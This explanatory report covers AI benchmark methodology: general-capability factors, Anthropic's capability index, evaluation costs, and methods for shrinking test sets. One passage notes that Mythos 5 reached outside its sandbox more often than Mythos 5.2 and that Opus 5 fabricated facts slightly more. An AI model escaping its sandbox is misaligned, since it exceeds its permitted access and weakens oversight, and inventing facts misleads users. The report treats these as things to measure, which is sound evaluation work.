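Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared how pairs of tests ranked the models that took both, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories.

Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. A model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on almost any test, so scores on different tests would correlate even if developers had improved each skill separately. Epoch AI acknowledges that correlations tend to be higher between tests whose results cover models with a wide range of release dates. For a release decision, testers mostly compare models that came out within months of each other, so general improvement over time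 explains less of the agreement.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) applied principal component analysis separately to models from different periods. This method finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models. On four tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, that combination captured 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when developers introduced models trained to reason at length.

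These figures fit the idea that recent models are more specialised, but they come from only eight models in the first period and four in the second. With four models, the first combination captures at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Saturation could also explain some of the drop. If every model scores near the top of a test, the remaining differences are largely noise, which doesn't correlate across tests. Krakauer treats the results as descriptive until more data are available.

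One factor explains less of the variation in scores when the collection of tests is broader. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first factor accounts for about half of it. A second, much weaker factor separates models that are good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from models with the opposite pattern. The five models that score highest on this factor are all versions of Claude, so Epoch calls it "Claudiness". Its statistical significance is borderline, but it matches Anthropic's known focus on coding agents. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared predicted scores with real ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on the coding test SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability implied, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that involves images.

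Other researchers have found one general factor or three separate ones. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, from a project on measuring AI abilities, these findings differ mainly because the studies cover different generations of models and too narrow a range of tests. The number of factors therefore depends partly on which models and tests are included. For example, a set of tests that includes no images can't show that some models are weak at handling them.

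In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used a far larger sample of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, with their answers to individual questions from six test sets. They compared six possible structures and preferred one with a general ability plus a separate component for each test set. General ability rose strongly with model size. The instruction-following component was not significantly related to size and depended on how developers had trained the model. Some training was associated with better instruction following but worse results on MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, which suggests that improving a model on one dimension can make it worse on another.

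Hardy and colleagues then ranked the models by general ability alone, after correcting for differences in how contributors had built them. Only one model from the top 1% of the original leaderboard was still in the top 1%, although about 90% of those in the top tenth stayed there. A single index can therefore separate strong models from weak ones much more reliably than it can identify the best model. The leaderboard contained open models, many of them variants of the same few originals, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier models.

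The general factor has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". In the deep case, models have one underlying ability, and improving it improves everything. In the contingent case, abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them at once because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases, but the implications for safety testing differ. If the deep explanation is right, a rise in the index suggests that untested dangerous abilities have improved too. If the contingent one is right, the index may be a poor guide to those abilities, and each needs its own test. Epoch AI sees Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent explanation. Nobody has settled the matter, so it would be reckless to skip testing a dangerous ability because the overall index has barely moved.

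### Why ability says little about behaviour or safeguards

Item response theory assumes that more ability leads to a higher score on every test in the collection. But propensities can get better or worse as ability rises. Mythos 5.2 is better at cybersecurity than Mythos 5 but reached outside its sandbox far less often. Anthropic found that Opus 5 answered factual questions more accurately than Opus 4.8 but also made up facts slightly more often. If testers added such results to an ability index, they would be treating good behaviour as a sign of skill.

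Safeguards are even less suited to an ability scale, because they are partly built into the product around the model. For example, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 have the same underlying ability but very different protections. Both would score about the same on a biology test with Fable's classifiers switched off, and the test would not measure how well those classifiers work.

A weighted average that includes safety scores has a different weakness, because high scores elsewhere can offset a safety failure. A model that scores 95 on nine dimensions and 45 on resistance to jailbreaks has the same average, 90, as a model that scores 90 on all ten, but the first could be unacceptable to release. This is why developers set capability thresholds for individual risks, and why safeguard and propensity results need their own limits, which a gain in coding cannot offset.

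### How Anthropic uses its own capability index

Anthropic uses an index to assess whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is a question about overall ability. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably involve automated research. For the second condition, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of the pace of progress that it can attribute to AI. An index that covers several years can show whether new models are improving faster than the earlier trend.

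Anthropic has adapted Epoch's method to its own results. According to a third-party web page titled *Epoch AI*, the version used for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, covered about 300 models and hundreds of test sets, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests with the public ones, so its values are not comparable with those on Epoch's leaderboard.

In July 2026, Opus 5 scored 162.1 on the index (95% confidence interval 158.0 to 167.3) and Mythos 5 scored 161.3 (157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic calls the two statistically indistinguishable. It estimates the uncertainty by recalculating the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the test sets, which shows how much a score depends on the choice of tests. When Epoch AI launched its index, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If that also holds here, the interval for Opus 5 covers nearly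 two doublings.

Despite the near-tie, the two models differ clearly in some areas. Opus 5 is substantially worse than Mythos 5 at turning software flaws into working attacks, and it did worse in the protein-design experiment that counted against it in the biology assessment. But Opus 5 did better on most measures of alignment. Results are mixed even within AI research. Opus 5 made one language-model training task run 14.2 times as fast, compared with 8.4 times for Mythos 5, but it passed fewer of the complex tests for a newly written compiler, 80.9% compared with 85.3%.

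Anthropic once relied more on such research tasks, because a model that failed them probably could not speed up research much. Opus 5 and other recent models now beat the strongest human results on all but two of them, so success no longer separates a useful assistant from a model that could replace researchers. An index can keep measuring progress as long as testers add harder tests. On the index, Opus 5 is above the trend line that Anthropic fitted to frontier models before Mythos Preview. Anthropic interprets this as the same change it saw with Mythos Preview rather than a further acceleration, but concedes that the evidence is not conclusive.

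Detecting an acceleration from an index is harder than ranking models. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months when noise was moderate. But when they simulated steady progress, it wrongly detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. On real data, it found that the yearly gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units around April 2024, just short of a doubling. The essay on the y-axis suggests that the tests themselves could have produced this change, because people design benchmarks with current models in mind. Even if the acceleration is real, the index does not show its cause, which could be more computing power, better training methods or AI doing part of the research.

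Anthropic therefore combines the index with internal measures of how much AI speeds up its work, most of which it keeps private for competitive reasons. The internal measures showed no jump when staff began using Opus 5. The company gives most weight to its researchers' daily experience with the model. The model did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. Outsiders can examine the published index values, but they cannot check what the researchers experienced.

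## What does a broad set of tests cost?

For automated tests, testers can estimate the bill from a few quantities:

total cost = configurations × tasks × repeats × (tokens per rollout × price per token + environment + scoring) + task building + expert labour + human baselines

A configuration is one combination of snapshot, reasoning effort and agent scaffold. The environment term covers the computers the agent works on. A human baseline is the set of results from people who attempted the same tasks.

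Tokens don't all have the same price. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) gives this formula for a single rollout, summed over every call to the model:

cost of a rollout = Σ (p_U U + p_R R + p_W W + p_O O) + tools

U is new input, R is input the provider has already processed and cached, W is input it writes to the cache, and O is the model's output. Each p is the matching price.

Most of the tokens are usually input, because an agent sends the whole conversation back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a 50-step rollout ends with a conversation of 100,000 tokens, but its total input is 2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2.55 million tokens. A 100-step rollout uses 10.1 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the input.

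In *CFAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents in construction finance, about 97% of the tokens were input. Running its 40 tasks five times each used 9.9 million input tokens and 0.3 million output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the input cost $49.50 and the output $7.50. The total matches the $57 reported for Claude Opus 4.8, or under 30 cents per rollout. A model that generates long reasoning before answering would cost more.

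Caching can greatly reduce the bill. In the 24 rollouts described in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026), 78.6% of the input came from the cache. If cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the input bill falls by about 71%, ignoring any charge for writing to the cache. Published costs that include this discount are therefore hard to compare with those that don't.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

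The most detailed public cost figures for a broad set of agent tests come from HAL, Princeton's leaderboard. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 rollouts for about $40,000, or $1.84 each. These covered 9 models on 9 test sets in web navigation, coding, scientific research and customer service. The team also varied the agent scaffold and ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort. Their test harness ran on hundreds of virtual machines in parallel, which cut the running time from weeks to hours. The logs contain 2.5 billion tokens, about 115,000 per rollout.

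At that average price, the 450,000 rollouts in the earlier example of 50 test sets would cost about $828,000. But costs varied widely between test sets. A run through ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, cost $13 on average, while one through Online Mind2Web, which tests agents on live websites, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues skipped Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens, 150 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash, the cheapest model they tested.

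Higher spending often brought little or no gain in accuracy. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with a scaffold called SeeAct cost $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scaffold, Browser-Use, cost $1,577 and was two percentage points less accurate. Because both the model and the scaffold changed, we can't tell from this comparison which caused the ninefold difference in cost. The most expensive model was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one of the nine test sets. In the other eight, testers could get at least the same accuracy for less money from a cheaper model or a mix of models.

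More reasoning effort did not reliably help either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher effort settings for four models in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and test set. Accuracy was equal or lower at the higher setting in 21. The paper's abstract describes this as higher effort "reducing accuracy in the majority of runs", which is too strong because the 21 include ties. If effort made no difference and there were no ties, chance would produce a lower score in about 18 of the 36, give or take 3. The result is therefore weak evidence that extra reasoning lowers accuracy, but it shows that testers can't assume a more expensive setting will score higher. How far a larger token budget can raise a model's score is a separate question.

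Kapoor and colleagues ran most combinations only once because repeats were too expensive. Running everything eight times would cost about $320,000, according to a post on the AI platform Hugging Face, *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Averaging eight runs makes the error from random variation between runs about 2.8 times smaller (the square root of 8), but it does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of tasks. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, also used a single run per model, as the original OSWorld did. It suggests that the original used one run because testing a model could cost up to thousands of dollars and because little variation was expected across more than 300 tasks.

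The HAL team spent about $1,000 on a customer-service test, then discovered that the scaffold's examples included real test questions and had to discard the results. Some of HAL's published costs are also too high, because the figures for one coding scaffold, SWE-Agent, don't include the discount for cached input.

### How much the scaffold adds to the bill

The Hugging Face post reports an even wider spread from Exgentic, a $22,000 comparison of agent configurations. The most expensive configuration cost 33 times as much as the cheapest on identical tasks, which the post attributes to the choice of scaffold. A later experiment that kept the model fixed found much smaller differences.

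In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three agent scaffolds (which they call harnesses): Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. They could calculate costs for five. For some of these models, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, and for another it cost three to four times as much. The differences came from the instructions and tool descriptions sent at every step, how much of the conversation the scaffold kept, and how many steps the model took. A scaffold that sends little text per step can still be the most expensive if the model needs more steps with it.

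No scaffold had the best pass rate with every model. On the 45 hardest coding tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, and rerunning the same scaffold changed just as many. But the choice of scaffold did matter for some models. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other scaffolds with one model and 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with another.

*Finding the Right Fit* (2026) covers 66 pairings of model and scaffold and concludes that cost varies with the scaffold as much as score does. It counted only one run per task and did not match all settings, so it can't separate the effect of the scaffold from chance as well as Liu and Han could. For a developer with dozens of test sets, a short trial of several scaffolds on the model being tested would be worth paying for, because a fourfold difference in cost would turn a $100,000 programme into a $400,000 one,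 possibly with no gain in accuracy.

### From answering questions to doing research

The table gives the cost of running one model, or one model with its scaffold, on a whole test set. The last row comes from *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) and the others from the Hugging Face post.

| Type of test | Test set | What one evaluation covers | Cost | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
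| Questions and answers | HELM | 42 scenarios | $85–$10,926 | 2022 |
| Agent | ScienceAgentBench | 102 data-analysis tasks | $0.19–$77 | April 2026 |
| Agent | SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 software problems | $4–$1,600 | April 2026 |
| Agent | Online Mind2Web | 300 tasks on websites | $5–$1,610 | April 2026 |
| Agent | GAIA | Questions that need web search and reasoning | $7.80–$2,829 | April 2026 |
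| Research | MLE-bench | 75 machine-learning competitions | About $5,500 | 2024 paper, o1-preview |
| Research | PaperBench | Reproducing 20 research papers | About $9,500 | 2025 paper, o1 |
| Formal mathematics | AutoformBench | 341 proofs that a computer can check | At most $68,200 (limit of $200 per task) | November 2026 |

HELM's figures cover only models that the team paid to use through their developers' services. The open models needed 540 to 4,200 hours on graphics processors instead, and the post puts the total for all 30 models at about $100,000. Even tests with short answers can be expensive, as HELM's upper figure shows, if they need many answers from a large model with a high price per token.

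The figures for the four agent tests come from HAL's live leaderboard, so they include runs made after the 2025 paper. Here too, expensive runs did not always score well. On GAIA, one of the most expensive runs scored 28.5%, while another agent scored 57.6% for $1,686. Costs for other coding tests are similar. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass through the full SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, and one through SWE-bench Multimodal costs over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models.

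The original papers support the main assumptions behind the figures for the two research tests. *MLE-bench* (2024) allows up to 24 hours for each of its 75 competitions, or 1,800 hours in total. At the post's price of $1.50 per hour, that much time on a graphics processor costs $2,700, and model use accounts for the other $2,800 or so of the $5,500 total. That total covers a single pass, but MLE-bench results normally use three, so a standard result would cost about $16,500.

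The post puts the cost of PaperBench at $9,320, based on 20 rollouts at $400 each plus $66 to grade each one. Twelve hours of processor time per rollout would add $360. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) confirm the grading cost in *PaperBench*.

In AutoformBench, a model has to turn a written proof into code that a proof checker accepts, and it can spend up to $200 on each task. Arnal and colleagues ran nine models once on all 341 tasks, which could cost up to $68,200 per model and $613,800 in total. At $200 each, the 450,000 rollouts in the earlier example would cost $90 million. An agent that can't find a proof may keep trying until its budget runs out, so a hard test can cost a lot even when the model gets a low score. There were 59 tasks that no model solved, and those alone could cost up to $11,800 per model.

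Testers don't always pay list prices. *FutureSim* (2026), which tests agents on forecasting, ran GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 through subscriptions at about $220 a month each. Paying by the token might have cost ten times as much. A developer testing its own model presumably pays less than the list price for the computing, but it also uses processors that could have trained or served models.

### What rollout counts leave out

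Automatic scoring can cost more than the rollouts. The 24 rollouts in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* cost $14.36, while a single pass by one of the four automatic graders cost between $9.81 and $80.92, or 0.7 to 5.6 times as much. The Hugging Face post estimates that grading PaperBench with o1 instead of the smaller o3-mini would raise the cost from $66 to about $830 per paper. Grading all 20 papers with o1 would cost $16,600, twice as much as the rollouts.

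Human graders are even more expensive. Starace and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt at reproducing a paper. At an assumed $100 an hour, 20 hours would cost $2,000, about 30 times as much as the o3-mini grader. On attempts that experts had already graded, the o3-mini grader achieved an F1 score of 0.83, where 1 would mean full agreement with the experts. That may be good enough to compare models, but people still have to check difficult cases and grade the attempts used to test the grader.

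Building the tasks can cost more than running them. PaperBench's rubrics contain 8,316 requirements, and each paper's rubric took several weeks of work with one of the paper's original authors. If one person spent three weeks on each of the 20 papers, the work would take 2,400 hours and cost $240,000 at the same assumed rate. That is about 25 times the cost of one full run, although testers can reuse the rubrics for many models. AutoformBench also needed specialists at PhD level or above to write its formal statements, and other experts to review them.

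Testing human experts for comparison adds to the cost. METR's RE-Bench, a set of seven research engineering tasks, includes 71 attempts by experts, according to the Hugging Face post. If each attempt took the full eight hours, the experts worked 568 hours, which would cost $56,800 at $100 an hour. A single pass by a model costs $140 to $840 in processor time, plus tokens. In PaperBench, researchers with machine-learning PhDs spent 48 hours on a paper, and the comparison covered only three of the 20 papers.

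Public cost figures for expert red teaming and laboratory uplift trials are hard to find, but the number of participants allows a rough estimate. In Anthropic's bacteriophage scenario for Mythos 5.2, 16 people worked with the model. If each had taken 16 hours, their time alone would have cost $25,600 at the assumed rate. A control group of the same size would double that, and the graders' time would add to the total. A trial in a real laboratory would also need equipment, materials and safety supervision. These studies produce very few rollouts, so a budget based on rollout counts would leave out most of their cost.

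Experts may also have to help during automated tests. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that people should step in when an agent runs into an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle websites use to keep out bots). This helps testers get closer to measuring the most a model can do, but they can't repeat such an experiment hundreds of times.

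Engineers' time is another large expense. Before HAL, setting up one test set could take a person-week, so 50 test sets might occupy one engineer for about a year. Kapoor and colleagues' common harness cut this to hours per test set, but they still had to fix scaffolds that broke when providers changed their services. One bug in their logging software took months to resolve. Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month, even for its highest tier of customers, so larger runs needed special approval. Isolating dangerous tests from real systems adds further costs.

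### Why tests get more expensive while models get cheaper

Prices per token have generally fallen, but *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) found that the trend in testing costs depends on whether testers want the same performance as before or the best available. The paper combined Epoch AI's records of the tokens models used in three tests with prices from April 2024 to November 2025.

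To follow the price of a fixed level of performance, they fitted this equation:

log(price of test) = β₀ + β₁ × log(score / (1 − score)) + β₂ × time

The second term accounts for differences in score, so β₂ gives the yearly change in price for models that score the same. They fitted the equation to models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the price fell 5.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.4 to 11.5). On a set of mathematics contest problems, it fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9).

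Gundlach and colleagues put the price decline at 5- to 10-fold a year. The evidence for coding is much weaker. Their estimate for SWE-bench Verified is 4.7-fold, but it rests on 13 data points and its interval runs from 0.7 to 32.2, so the price may not have fallen. Better algorithms seem to have contributed most to the overall decline, about threefold a year. Cheaper hardware and competition between providers account for the rest.

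Over the same period, the cost of running the best-performing model on these tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Newer models are often larger and reason for longer, so they can use enough extra computing to outweigh the lower price per unit. For example, if the price of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much computing, the best result costs ten times as much. The estimate for the best models is rough because each test had only five to seven record-setting models.

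Suppose a test of the best model costs $1,000 today. If the cost of testing a model that matches today's score falls fivefold each year, it will be $200 next year and $40 the year after. If the cost of testing the best model triples each year, it will be $3,000 and then $9,000. After two years, the best model will cost 225 times as much to test as one that only matches today's score. Both rates are the slowest in their ranges, and neither trend has to continue.

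The MLE-bench and PaperBench figures are poor guides to a 2026 budget. A newer model could probably match o1-preview or o1 for much less money, but pre-release tests are run on the strongest model, which may use far more computing on the same tasks.

### Paying early, and who cannot pay

In his talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Cottier argues from these opposite trends that expensive tests are worth paying for early. When a capability first appears, few people can afford to use it. He estimates that the price of a given level of performance then falls 9- to 900-fold a year, so many more people soon have access. Tests at the frontier can give advance warning, and he thinks doing them thoroughly and in time might cost millions of dollars a year.

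Suppose a model can carry out a cyberattack, but only with $10,000 of computing. A tester who stops at $1,000 will record a failure. If the price falls tenfold a year, the attack will cost $1,000 after one year and $100 after two. By then, defenders will have lost most of the warning time they could have had.

Gundlach and colleagues found a slower decline than Cottier, partly because they counted all the tokens a model used in a test, including the extra tokens models use when they reason at length. Even a 5- to 10-fold fall supports his argument. It is less certain that the price of dangerous abilities falls as fast as the price of answering science questions, especially since the coding result is so uncertain. A research group that only wants to record long-term progress can reasonably wait a year and pay less, but a developer deciding whether to release a model can't wait that long.

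Developers can afford broad testing more easily than outsiders can. The Hugging Face post cites training costs of $50 million to $100 million for frontier models. HAL's $40,000 is less than 0.1% of that, and the hypothetical $828,000 programme is under 2%. But for a university group, a single PaperBench run can be a serious expense. The post argues that academics, journalists and AI safety institutes now run out of money before they reach technical limits. This is more convincing for academics and journalists than for well-funded government institutes, since the post also mentions that AISI has run agents for millions of steps.

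Gundlach and colleagues also say that academics are being priced out, while private companies such as Artificial Analysis have the money to test many models. Those companies publish only part of what they collect. HAL shares all its logs, but it relied on grants and on free model access from OpenAI, whose models it tests. By April 2026, it had paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

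## How much can be cut without losing what the tests are for?

A developer on a fixed budget can test fewer dimensions, use fewer tasks for each, or give the model fewer attempts at each task. All of these save money, and a few formulas give the amount of precision lost.

If a model passes a share p of n independent tasks, the standard error of its score is:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The margin of error at 95% confidence is 1.96 times the standard error. Suppose the budget allows 10,000 rollouts, one per task, and the model passes about half of them.

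| Dimensions | Tasks per dimension | Margin for one score | Margin for the difference between two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 3.1 points | 4.4 points |
| 50 | 200 | 6.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 100 | 100 | 9.8 points | 13.9 points |

Spreading the same number of rollouts over ten times as many dimensions makes each margin of error about three times as wide (√10 is 3.2). With 100 dimensions, testers might attribute a 10-point gain in a dangerous capability to chance. A 3-point margin on all 100 would take 100,000 rollouts, which would cost $184,000 instead of $18,400 at HAL's average price of $1.84 per rollout.

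The developer could divide the rollouts unevenly, giving 1,000 to each of the five most dangerous dimensions and sharing the other 5,000 among the remaining 95. The five would keep their 3-point margin, while the rest would have about 52 tasks each and a margin of nearly 14 points. The wider margin may be acceptable for a dimension where only a large change would affect the release.

### New tasks or more attempts at the same ones?

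When a model makes k attempts at each of n tasks, its average score has two sources of error:

variance = s_task²/n + s_run²/(nk)

Here s_task² measures how much the model's true pass rate varies from task to task, and s_run² measures how much the result varies between attempts at the same task. The standard error is the square root of the total, and extra attempts at each task shrink only the second term.

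Suppose s_task² is 0.15 and s_run² is 0.10. (For pass-or-fail results they add up to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 here.) With 1,000 rollouts, the standard error is 1.6 points for 1,000 tasks tried once, 2.9 points for 200 tasks tried five times, and 5.6 points for 50 tasks tried 20 times. Even with unlimited attempts at the 50 tasks, the standard error would be 5.5 points.

HELM, Stanford's collection of question sets, puts each question to a model with three different sets of worked examples in the prompt. In *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) also found that the same number of calls to the model gave more reliable results when they used more questions and picked one set of examples at random for each.

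If suitable new tasks cost nothing to make, one attempt at each is therefore the best use of a budget for measuring an average. Repeats become worthwhile when tasks are expensive. If building a task costs c_task and a rollout costs c_run, the most efficient number of attempts is:

k = √((c_task/c_run) × (s_run²/s_task²))

With the variances above, k is about 8 if a task costs $200 and a rollout costs $2. If 20 models share the task, its cost per model falls to $10 and k falls to about 2.

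Repeats are also more useful when testers compare two models on the same tasks. Hard tasks lower both scores, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out, and variation between attempts makes up more of the remaining error. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) describes a large experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, who ran six agent configurations on the 500 coding tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two randomness settings. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between runs. According to the power analysis, detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 full runs, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes about 36.

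A standard formula reproduces both figures. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two agents whose scores have a standard deviation σ from run to run, each agent needs about 15.7 × σ²/δ² runs. With σ = 1.5 points, that gives 9 runs for a 2-point difference and 36 for a 1-point difference. On a 500-task test set, 36 runs take 18,000 rollouts per agent, more than the entire budget in the first example.

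Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's own experiment had one task, improving a program that predicts late flights. They ran six pairings of agent scaffold and model 52 times each under fixed settings, and scored each resulting program by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. For a typical pairing, the standard deviation between identical runs was 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. With three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling the pairings apart would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, and the result would have applied only to this task.

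### How researchers shortened question sets

The best-known methods for cutting tests date from 2023 and 2024, when most test sets consisted of questions with short answers. Researchers wanted such methods partly because they were testing checkpoints saved during training as well as finished models. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, the Pythia project released 154 checkpoints for each of 16 small models, or 2,464 in total, and testing all the checkpoints of a small model could cost more than training it.

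Perlitz and colleagues examined how shrinking HELM would affect its results. They drew 1,000 random versions of the benchmark, sampling from its scenarios, datasets or individual questions, and checked how often the results changed. Dropping questions made little difference, because each scenario had more questions than it needed. Dropping whole scenarios was much riskier, because a different but equally reasonable selection could easily have ranked the models differently. This is a reason for a broad test programme to keep all its dimensions and use fewer questions in each.

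Flash-HELM uses little computing on weak models and more on strong ones. A new model first answers a sample of size 20, which gives a rough rank with a known margin of error. If it ranks 30th, give or take six places, it is 24th at best. The method treats every rank from 20 down as one tier, so testing stops there. A model that might belong in a higher tier goes on to samples of 50, 200 and 1,000, and a candidate for first place answers the full benchmark. On seven models not used to design the method, Flash-HELM kept the ranks close to those from the full benchmark while reducing computing by a factor of up to 200.

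These savings are smallest for the models that matter most in a release decision, because a new frontier model will probably rank near the top, where Flash-HELM requires the largest sample. Even the full HELM could not reliably distinguish the best model from the runner-up. Coarse-to-fine testing is more useful for sorting through dozens of early snapshots or scaffolds before the expensive tests begin.

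Another approach is to choose a few questions that represent all the others. In *tinyBenchmarks*, Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024) did this for MMLU, a set of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. They used the answers of nearly 300 models to fit a version of item response theory that allows for several abilities. This gave each question a set of numbers describing how difficult it is and which abilities it needs. They then clustered the questions into 100 groups with similar numbers and chose the question closest to the centre of each group as its "anchor".

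A new model answers only the 100 anchors, and each answer counts in proportion to the size of its group. The anchor for a group of 280 questions gets 2% of the weight. The program also estimates the model's abilities from its 100 answers and uses that estimate to predict how it would do on the other 13,900 questions. The final score is a weighted average of the anchor score and this prediction. For recent models, the final score differed from the score on the full set by 1.9 points on average.

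Most of this 140-fold reduction comes from accepting a much rougher score than 14,000 questions would give. If a model gets half of the questions right, a simple random sample of 100 would be off by about 4 points on average. The anchors roughly halve that error, which makes them as accurate as a random sample of about 400. Choosing the questions carefully therefore accounts for only about a fourfold reduction.

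Anchors also rely on new models making the same kinds of mistakes as old ones. Maia Polo and colleagues expect larger estimation errors when models fail easy questions but answer hard ones, and when abilities rise quickly. For models specialised in fields such as biology or finance, a simpler version that grouped questions only by which models had answered them correctly became less accurate. The version based on item response theory held up better. They recommend updating the anchors regularly with results from newer models.

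### Agent tests leave less to cut

A set of agent tasks may have only 50 or 100 tasks to begin with, and each takes a long rollout. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes running new agents only on tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier attempts have solved. A task that almost all agents solve, or almost none solve, contributes little to a ranking, for the same reason that a saturated test has little influence on Epoch AI's index. A task with a pass rate of 30% or 70% still provides 84% as much information about ability as one with a pass rate of 50%.

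To use the filter, testers first run five to ten agents on the full set and calculate how often the agents solve each task. Later agents do only the tasks whose solve rates fall in the middle band. If the band contains fewer than a tenth of the tasks, testers widen it. They also run the full set from time to time, and choose new tasks if the short and full versions no longer rank agents similarly.

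On seven test sets, the filter removed between 44% and 70% of the tasks. On the six of those sets that come from HAL, it would save about $450 of the $720 cost of running a typical agent, assuming every task costs the same. The filter failed on an eighth set, SciCode, where only 4 of 65 tasks fell in the band.

The shortened sets ranked agents much as the full sets did. On tasks from Online Mind2Web, a web-navigation test that was among the most expensive in HAL, the average correlation with the full ranking was 0.92, compared with 0.81 for random selections of the same size. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, however, both correlations were 0.98, so a random half of the tasks would have worked just as well.

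Predicting actual scores was harder. Ndzomga compared several selection methods and took the best one for each test set. For agents with an unfamiliar scaffold, these methods still ordered about 90% of pairs of agents correctly but explained only 65% of the variation in full scores, down from 90% under easier conditions. The pairs they got wrong were probably those with similar scores, such as a new model and its closest rival. Ndzomga advises against using the filter for claims about absolute ability.

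Testers can also save money by cutting steps from each task. PaperBench has a cheaper version, Code-Dev, that skips running the agent's code. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, this halves the cost of the rollouts to about $4,000 and cuts grading from $66 to $10 per paper. But Code-Dev can't show whether the code reproduces the paper's results, which was the purpose of the original test.

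### Harbor-Index

Harbor-Index, from September 2026, is a much more selective reduction, from 6,627 tasks in 54 test sets to 82 tasks in 29. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), Shi, Lin and colleagues first ran eight models on the full collection, each with two agent scaffolds and three attempts per task. This took about 300,000 rollouts and cost more than $300,000.

| Stage | What the team kept | Tasks left |
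|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Tasks that three leading models solved in at most a third of 18 attempts | 1,311 |
| Automated audit | Tasks whose instructions matched the scoring and whose difficulty seemed genuine, as judged by Gemini 3 Flash | 307 |
| Human review | Tasks that passed the same checks by 14 experienced reviewers | More than 110 |
| Senior panel | The most difficult, varied and informative tasks | 100 |
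| Repair | Tasks that still worked and were still hard after the team fixed faults | 82 |

Harbor-Index keeps the hard tasks that Ndzomga's filter removes. Ndzomga found that selecting only the hardest tasks ranked agents badly, and the audit by Shi and colleagues suggests a reason. Human reviewers rejected about a third of the hardest candidates because they were broken. For example, one task required exact wording that its instructions never mentioned, so a correct solution would fail. A task that no agent can pass costs money to run and adds no information, while a hard task that works leaves room to measure progress. Telling them apart takes expert time, so this method can't be fully automated.

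GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's Codex scaffold did best on Harbor-Index, solving 28.0% of the tasks for $178. Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude Code solved 20.7% for $269, and Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini CLI solved 13.4% for $74. Harbor-Index is cheap enough to run on every important snapshot, whereas one pass through all 6,627 tasks cost over $6,000 on average.

With 82 tasks and one attempt at each, however, GPT-5.5's score has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. It solved 23 tasks and Opus 4.8 solved 17, a difference that could well be due to chance. The scores are also low partly because the selection removed every task the leading models usually solved. A score of 28% on Harbor-Index therefore can't be converted into a score on the original 6,627 tasks.

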